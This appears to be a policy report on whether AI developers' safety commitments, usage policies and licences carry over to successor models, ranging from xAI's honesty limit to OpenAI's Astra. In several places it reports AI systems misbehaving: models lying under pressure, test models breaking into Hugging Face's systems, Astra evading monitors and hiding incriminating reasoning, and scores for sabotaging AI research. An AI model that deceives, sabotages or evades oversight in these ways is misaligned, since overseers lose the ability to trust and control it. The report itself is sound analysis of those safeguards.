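Two months after the dispute, Google changed the rule. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an increase in performance now requires a reassessment only if Google believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for considering the model's risks acceptable. This would have made its position in February much easier to defend, because it could have accepted that performance had risen sharply and still declined to reassess the model. The new framework does improve on the 2025 text by specifying a baseline for comparison, which is the last version of the model that underwent a full assessment. Google also says it may run lighter versions of its danger tests to help it decide whether to reassess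 a model, which should make the judgement less circular.

### Releases that companies described as exceptions

In three cases from 2025, the company's explanation was that the release was not the kind of model to which the usual practice applied.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When it added the model to ChatGPT in May, it explained that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, its leading reasoning model, and introduced no new ways of interacting with a model. OpenAI was thus comparing GPT-4.1 with its best model rather than with GPT-4o, which GPT-4.1 outperformed at coding and following instructions. This is a sensible baseline if the company has already assessed the stronger model and published the results. But OpenAI did not release o3 and its system card until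 16 April, so the public had no card for either model when GPT-4.1 came out.

Google gave a different reason for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It made the model available free to anyone on 25 March 2025 but published no information about safety testing, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google also said it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google published a short card later in April.

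British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its commitment from the Seoul summit and complained that the model card had no detail about outside evaluations. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). If so, Google had kept a promise to test and was late only in telling the public. But the "experimental" label is a poor reason for the delay, because a model that anyone can use for free poses the same risks whatever stage of development the company assigns to it.

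Google's later frameworks leave less room for this argument, at least about testing, because they refer to a model's first external deployment. The 2026 version exempts some low-risk deployments, such as giving access to a few trusted testers, but that would not describe the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The timing of publication still depends partly on how a release is labeled. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report once per model family, with the next to follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under such a policy, a company can delay the report for months by keeping a model in "preview", even if millions of people are using the model.

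The third case involves xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 with an unusually clear limit. xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

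This argument has some merit, because a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how a programming tool behaves. But a coding model can act on its own inside a company's software, where a false report about what it has done could do damage. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with such models. The limit as she describes it also had no exception for specialized models, though xAI could have written one into the framework a week earlier. A company that announces an exception only after a model has failed can extend it to almost any successor, because most models have some main purpose. A later general model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit.

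### Legal definitions in California and the EU

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", which leaves companies some discretion, but a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it determines when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

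This makes a company's own definition part of its legal position. Google's 2026 framework refers to a "substantial modification" in the same passage as its two conditions for a fresh assessment, probably because of the Californian law. If those conditions also govern Google's reports under SB 53, then whether the public receives a new report could depend on whether Google believes an old justification still holds. Outsiders can at least read the definition in advance and compare it with what the company does.

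SB 53 is more exact about which models count as frontier models. The threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations in training, counting any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the updated model is covered even though neither round of training would have been enough by itself. As with Anthropic's old baseline, a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into many small updates.

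Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, by contrast, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and anything the original developer later builds on that run is part of the same model. This training-run test looked weak as a trigger for new assessments, but the weakness matters less in the EU because the developer's duties continue throughout the model's life. A developer that calls a release an update is therefore still responsible for the release's risks, though it may not have to repeat the whole process.

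The guidelines apply a compute fraction only when a different company modifies the model. As a rough guide, that company becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Few companies that adapt someone else's model will do nearly that much training. The fraction is a convenient way to spare small firms heavy duties but a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little further training.

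The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to testing whether a new model changes the risk. It lets a company rely on an earlier assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must generally have gone through the full assessment itself or been on the market before the Code appeared. To qualify, the new model must not pose a serious risk of harm in any materially different way that the company can foresee. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher, apart from minor differences that add no material risk, and there must be no known change in its design or safeguards that would make it more dangerous. A model that qualifies is exempt from several requirements, including independent outside evaluation of the risk in question.

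These conditions are fairly strict. In the example with steps of 1.5, a release that scored clearly higher on the relevant benchmarks would fail them even if the increases had not reached fourfold. The Code also makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model can need a new assessment for one risk and not for another. Suppose Gemini 3 Pro is the reference model for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Google's tests of harmful manipulation, the two models had the same maximum effect on people's beliefs, so the earlier assessment might be enough for that risk. The new model was more capable in cybersecurity, so Google would find it much harder to argue that the earlier assessment was enough there.

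## Usage policies, licences and limits on access

Google's rules for customers apply to its services, whichever model runs them, so its rules on spam already covered Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it. Google still had to decide whether the model needed a new risk assessment.

Companies have three main ways to control who uses their models and for what, and each works differently when a new model arrives. A usage policy applies to a service, so it covers a new model by default, but the company can rewrite it for every model at once. An open-weight licence, which comes with a model that anyone can download, applies to a single release. The company usually can't withdraw that licence, but the licence doesn't give anyone a right to the next model. A company can also limit access to a particular model, for example by offering it only to selected security firms, and then has to decide again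 for each successor.

### What current usage policies cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all leave out the names of individual models.

| Company | What the policy covers | Notice of changes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its "products or services" | Emails to customers | Contracts with some governments; adjusted safeguards for approved users |
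| OpenAI | Its "services" | Updates for anyone who signs up | Case-by-case approval of a partner and a use |
| Google | Generative AI in products and services that refer to the policy | No procedure in the policy | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, or where public benefits outweigh harms |

This kind of scope has continued to cover later models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), from June of that year, covered the company's "products and services", so each Claude model since added to those services has come under the policy without any change to its scope. Google last modified its policy in December 2024, before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's wording leaves a gap, because the policy covers a new product only if Google makes that product refer to the policy.

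The rules themselves are much less stable. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update*, which announced a revision in August 2025, called the policy "a living document". As part of the revision, Anthropic explained that its extra requirements for sensitive uses such as legal and medical advice, including human oversight, applied only when a model's output went to consumers, and not to dealings between businesses. The current policy, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, applies the requirements to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation". A business that used the same model throughout could therefore have had to follow different rules over time.

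Customers usually hear about such changes in advance. OpenAI announced its latest revision on 21 October 2026 and put it into effect thirty days later. Anthropic gave about a month's notice in 2025 and promises to email customers when it updates the policy. But notice doesn't give customers a say, and contract law determines whether a change binds existing customers.

Exceptions can also weaken a ban without removing it. Google added its exceptions in December 2024, and *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the update as introducing no new policies. That is hard to accept, because an exception for any use whose public benefits substantially outweigh its harms could apply to almost every rule in the document. Anthropic can agree different restrictions with a government if it judges that those restrictions and its safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. OpenAI's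 exceptions are narrower as written, since each applies only to "the approved partner, use, and conditions". That list does not include the model, so a partner with approval for a use could probably continue it with a much more capable successor, unless the conditions specify a model.

### The Llama licences

The terms of Meta's licences for its Llama models changed considerably in two years.

| Release | Main terms or changes |
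|---|---|
| Llama 1, February 2023 | Non-commercial research only, for people whose applications Meta approved |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Commercial use allowed; very large companies need Meta's permission; nobody may use the model's output to improve other language models |
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Products must display "Built with Meta Llama 3" |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Developers may use output to improve other models, if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name |
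| Llama 3.2, September 2024 | People and companies based in the EU get no rights to the models that process images |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | The same EU exclusion, which now affects the whole release because every model processes images |

These changes gave users more freedom in some cases and less in others, but none altered the licence for an earlier release. A company in Paris that built a product on Llama 3.1 could keep using that model after Meta excluded European companies from Llama 4. The Llama licences since 2023 allow Meta to terminate a user's rights for breaking the terms, but give it no general right to terminate them at will. Meta would also struggle to recall files people have already downloaded.

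Meta applies its rule for very large companies separately to each Llama version. A company needs Meta's permission to use a version if it had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before that version came out. Suppose a company had 600 million monthly users in June 2023 and 750 million in March 2024. It could use Llama 2, released in July 2023, without asking, and it would keep that right however much it grew. It would need permission to use Llama 3, released in April 2024.

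Meta also attached to each licence a use policy that banned military uses. In November 2024, however, it announced that it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors. The general ban stayed in place, but chosen partners were exempt, as with OpenAI's exceptions.

A licence for one model creates no duty to publish the next, and Meta's public statements did little to create one. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that Meta was "committed to open source AI". He argued that open models would become the industry standard, and that Meta could afford to give them away because it did not make its money by selling access to them. Developers could reasonably have expected later models to be open too, but he had said in an interview that April that Meta would stop publishing weights if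 a model's abilities changed in a way that made this irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, but did not release the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions. Meta had not broken any licence, and Zuckerberg's letter had not promised to publish any particular future model. Still, the change was a loss for developers who had planned around Meta's open models. They could keep using Llama, but an old model becomes less useful as competitors adopt better ones.

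### Two reversals on military use

OpenAI's usage policy used to prohibit activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 OpenAI replaced this with a broader rule against using its services to harm oneself or others. The new rule gave "develop or use weapons" as one example, but the policy no longer mentioned the military.

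Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, a news summary, lists both of the old phrases as removed. The phrases were removed, but the summary is misleading about weapons because the new policy still banned developing them. OpenAI dropped the ban on military work as such. An army could now ask for help with paperwork or with defending its networks, and OpenAI wanted to be able to discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI's changelog describes the revision only as making the policy "clearer" and more specific to each service, and does not mention that it opened the services to a new group of customers.

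The edit applied immediately to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier, and then to every later model. It did not require anyone to decide whether a particular model was suitable for military work.

OpenAI has since put some limits back. Its *Usage policies* (2025) banned "weapons development, procurement, or use", and the same phrase appears in the policy that took effect in November 2026. The 2026 policy also requires OpenAI's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use, and refers to a separate set of principles for such work. Those principles rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". They do not require a person to approve each action a system takes, and do not exclude all work on selecting targets.

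These principles apply to OpenAI's technology in general, so OpenAI doesn't need new ones for each model. But it bases its list of unsupported uses partly on its "current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks, and safeguards", so it could have reason to shorten the list if a later model is more reliable. OpenAI expects to clarify the principles case by case, somewhat as courts do, and to share the precedents with "the company", so outsiders may not see how the principles' meaning changes.

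Google reversed a promise about its own conduct. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

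On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. They call for "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

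Google's 2018 pledge ruled out certain products, whereas the new text commits Google to a way of making decisions, which a weapons project could satisfy if Google judged the oversight adequate. Google kept the pledge for almost seven years, so it also covered the first Gemini models, which did not exist in 2018. But Google had warned from the start that the list "may evolve". It could amend the pledge despite its wide scope, and when it deleted the list, the promise ended for every model at once.

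Google's policy for customers is a poor substitute because it regulates what customers do rather than what Google builds. It also contains no specific ban on weapons work, though it does prohibit tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, and the US government tried to cut it off from federal work. The details are unusually well documented because Anthropic went to court. The main sources are the August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in a parallel case in Washington. Both use the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the Department of War.

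The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It accessed the models through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the commercial policy restricted, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic could neither see how the department used a model nor stop a forbidden use.

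The court's account of the contract and negotiations does not quote any clause about later models. However, a new Claude Gov model supplied under the same agreement would probably have come with the same two restrictions, because they were part of a usage policy rather than the terms for a single model. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never offered any customer a model without such a policy. Its terms for US government buyers also make compliance with the usage policy a condition of using "the Services".

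That did not oblige the department to accept the new model. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model the way a software company updates a program. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. The department could therefore refuse each successor, and it could have used that power to ask for different terms.

The conflict began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new department platform, and the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. His rule, like Anthropic's restrictions, applied to services and would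 have covered each later model automatically.

Anthropic's reasons for the two restrictions would not apply equally well to later models. It believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the proposed limits came from how "these particular models behave". If a later model were reliable enough, that argument would no longer support a ban on that use. Anthropic's case against mass surveillance rested mainly on the law, which it said had not been written for what AI can do with large amounts of data about Americans, and a better model makes that problem worse.

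The department objected that a private supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations for the department, also argued that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception. Anthropic denied seeking any such role. Michael's concern about exceptions is understandable, since an army can't easily wait for a supplier's approval in the middle of an operation. In his memorandum, he also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war, but the court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the models once they were deployed.

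Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, each of which lets the department exclude suppliers from certain contracts. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

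The designation that Anthropic challenged in Washington applied to all its relevant "products or services", so as worded it also covered later models. In practice, the government and Anthropic soon resumed dealings over a new model, Mythos, on which Anthropic briefed officials in April. The California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and found this difficult to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

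On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused one of the two laws. It also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a national security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

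On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Anthropic kept its promise not to allow these two uses and lost an important customer as a result. But the lawsuits concern how the government punished the company, not whether the restrictions were enforceable. If the department had quietly broken them, Anthropic might never have known. Now that the department has cancelled its contracts, the restrictions don't limit what it does with another company's models.

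### Limits on access to a single model

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work called Project Glasswing. It said it did not plan to make that version, Mythos Preview, generally available, but that it wanted customers to be able to use models of the same class safely and at scale once it had developed better safeguards.

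Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview but planned to release similar models without that limit. It set no date for doing so and published no test for when the safeguards would be good enough. Fable 5 followed two months later, and protection then depended on how well its added safeguards worked. The release was consistent with what Anthropic had said, since the April announcement had not promised to keep such abilities from the public.

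Governments can restrict individual models too. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The directive named those two models, so restricting a successor would have required a separate decision.

Companies can limit access by user to avoid making a new decision for each model. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme verifies people who do defensive work. In April, OpenAI used it to offer GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. The verification system carried over to a later model, although OpenAI still had to decide which users would get that model.

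Anthropic's usage policy now refers to similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved users can access its "products and services" with adjusted safeguards, and the policy does not tie this access to a particular model. But Anthropic says only that it "may" offer such programmes, each with its own eligibility rules. Suppose a hospital's security team has approval to test its own network with one Claude model, and Anthropic then releases another that is much better at breaking into computers. The usage policy would cover the new model from its release, but it would not guarantee the team the same access as before or prevent Anthropic from giving that access to everyone.

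## When a later model reaches a threshold set in advance

The best evidence on whether commitments carry over comes from promises a company made before the model that triggered them existed, when it could not know how hard they would be to keep. Models have triggered four such promises since May 2025.

| Promise | Written | Triggering model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards (ASL-3) for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction | September 2023 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 20 months |
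| Anthropic: a sabotage risk report for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI: safeguards for models with "High" cybersecurity capability | April 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI: a halt to development at "Critical" cybersecurity capability until standards exist | April 2025 | Astra, August 2026 | 16 months |

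### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its best model was Claude 2. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Claude 2 was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to protect the weights of such a model well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. It also promised not to deploy the model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

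By the time a model came near the threshold, Anthropic had defined it more precisely as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It had ruled out the possibility that any earlier model was over the threshold. It could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold. In one of Anthropic's trials, people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with help from Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet.

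Besides the filters on conversations, the safeguards included more than 100 security controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without these safeguards because it had ruled out the need for them. Later in 2025 it applied ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5 but not to the smaller Haiku 4.5. The promise therefore depended on each model's abilities, as Anthropic had intended, and covered some models in each generation but not others.

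The dispute was about the security half of the promise. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop theft by certain employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic was entitled to amend its policy, and it may have been right that the original standard was too demanding, because a determined insider is very hard to stop. But the security promise that Anthropic kept in May 2025 was somewhat weaker than the one in force a month earlier, and Anthropic made the change when it must have known that Opus 4 was close to release.

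### What became of the sabotage reports

Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. The report concluded that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe by working against its operators was very low but not negligible. The promise set no deadline, so the delay did not break it. There seems to have been no public dispute about whether Anthropic kept the promise.

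What happened next is less clear. The promise had no end date, but on 24 February 2026, three months after making it, Anthropic switched to periodic risk reports, with a separate analysis for any significantly more capable model.

The old promise and the new policy would treat a run of similar models differently. Suppose Opus 4.5 scores 100 on some measure of ability, and a lead of ten points counts as both "clearly" and "significantly" more capable. Four successors then score 115, 118, 121 and 140. Under the promise of November 2025, each needs a sabotage report, because the baseline stays at 100. Under the new policy, only the models that score 115 and 140 need a separate analysis. The other two are within ten points of the model that scored 115, which Anthropic has already analysed, so their analysis can wait for the next periodic report.

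The new arrangement is in some ways better. It doesn't rely on a fixed baseline, which even small, cheap models eventually exceed, and the periodic reports cover other dangers as well as sabotage. Anthropic has also kept assessing the danger that the promise addressed, for example in its August 2026 risk report. But customers lost the assurance that each new flagship would get its own report around its release.

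Anthropic seems to have folded the original promise into the new policy. Most of its substance survived, but in its original form the promise applied to only one release. A less natural reading is that the original promise still stands, since Anthropic made it when launching a model and rewriting a policy does not automatically cancel a separate statement. In that case, the chapters in the periodic reports probably satisfy the promise for the models they examine closely, but may not for the rest.

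### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April of that year, was in place well before the next threshold was reached. A table in it lists each capability threshold with the associated risk and the required safeguards. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. The framework calls for protecting such a model against misuse by outsiders. It also calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", meaning measures against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, before OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale.

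In the November 2025 system card for its coding model *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI said it expected its models to cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026, and in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It did so as a precaution, as with Opus 4, because the model had passed the preset marks on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

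OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required some users to verify their identity. These were mainly safeguards against misuse. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place, and had therefore broken its own framework and, by doing so, California's SB 53. OpenAI denied this. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It had added a statement to the system card to clarify this.

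The two readings differ only for a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. According to that column, a model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's technical controls, and the company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. The column on safeguards has no such condition. On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

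OpenAI's reading makes more sense given the framework's purpose. To choose safeguards, the company identifies the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, then looks for measures against each. If a model can't act on its own for long, it can hardly escape the company's controls, so safeguards against escape would add little protection. The column's heading, "guidelines", also suggests some room for judgement.

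But the framework already let OpenAI take a lack of autonomy into account. It calls for a safeguards report, in which OpenAI explains how a model could cause severe harm and why its protections are good enough. One claim the framework lists for this report, under protection against a misaligned model, is that the model is "not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". OpenAI could therefore have accepted the Midas Project's reading and still relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to support that claim to the High standard instead of using it to show that the requirement did not apply.

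That would have been difficult, because OpenAI told Fortune that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes together with the judgement of its experts. The framework sets a high bar for this ability. A model must carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

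- On simulated attacks against computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI itself wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The outside laboratory Irregular gave the model a set of longer scenarios that required planning over many stages. It solved none of them.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average of 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to. GPT-5.2 had scored 0.75. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do.

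OpenAI may well have been right that the model fell short of the definition, but it used a different standard of proof for autonomy than for cybersecurity. It assumed that the model was over the cybersecurity threshold because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model was under the autonomy threshold, where its tests were weaker. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the framework.

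The disputed safeguards also concern large-scale use inside OpenAI, which outsiders can't observe. An early commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal use but complained that it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. It concluded that without such a standard, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In the Codex dispute, even if both sides had agreed that the requirement applied, the public would have had little basis for deciding whether OpenAI had met it.

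### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise was much more demanding for a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. In this case, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework's first version (OpenAI, 2023) had already limited development by level of risk.

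During testing in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident prompted OpenAI to tighten its controls shortly before it concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's response to the incident is hard to separate from its response to that conclusion, which makes it harder to judge whether the company kept its promise.

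| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical; paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned training run on hold; said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
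| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI paused only some of its development of Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for activities that did not meet the new controls, so work that complied could continue. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that the company continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while the largest run was on hold.

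The two-week pause also seems to have had less to do with the threshold than it first appears. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as following the Hugging Face incident and covering "certain" training for Astra. The pause may have begun before OpenAI had formed any view of Astra's level. The large run that stayed on hold longer was meant for future versions of Astra, not the one released in September, and OpenAI restarted it four days before formally designating Astra as Critical.

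Still, OpenAI did slow down, and doing so was expensive. It stopped a significant number of research workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and some were still waiting on 18 August. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that the new monitoring system required roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. These measures are consistent with OpenAI taking the threshold seriously.

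Whether these steps kept the promise depends largely on the word "until", because the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate standards. If it had specified them by 7 August, when it announced the stricter controls, it did not have to halt, and pausing the work that did not comply was the right response. OpenAI could also argue that Astra was not officially Critical before 1 September, by which time the safeguards were in place. That argument is weaker, because the framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level, and OpenAI had acted on that possibility since August.

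The weak point in the defence is that OpenAI had not published a Critical standard. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", but it did not do so. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, but kept the older framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the older framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, its announcement designating Astra as Critical still linked to the April 2025 version.

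The rewrite therefore did not appear before the release, nor did it appear soon afterwards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered some initial guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". There was no sign of a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

OpenAI had only "expected" to update the framework first, and the instruction to halt refers to standards it has specified, not ones it has published, so it could have had a complete internal standard in August. But outsiders can see only a list of the measures OpenAI took for Astra, which does not establish what every Critical model must have. If a successor to Astra comes out next year with weaker monitoring, no published standard would show that OpenAI had fallen below the minimum. On balance, OpenAI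 partly honoured the purpose of the promise by slowing down and adding safeguards. It did not carry out the halt that most readers would have expected from the text, and it did not do the work that was supposed to make a halt unnecessary.

How well the safeguards work is a separate question, and OpenAI's test results were mixed. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cybersecurity restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. However, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, and it was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the main safeguards, so the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is less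 certain than the refusal rates suggest.

OpenAI made that judgement itself, and released Astra to a limited set of organisations first. It planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", though with tighter limits on advanced cybersecurity work (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*).

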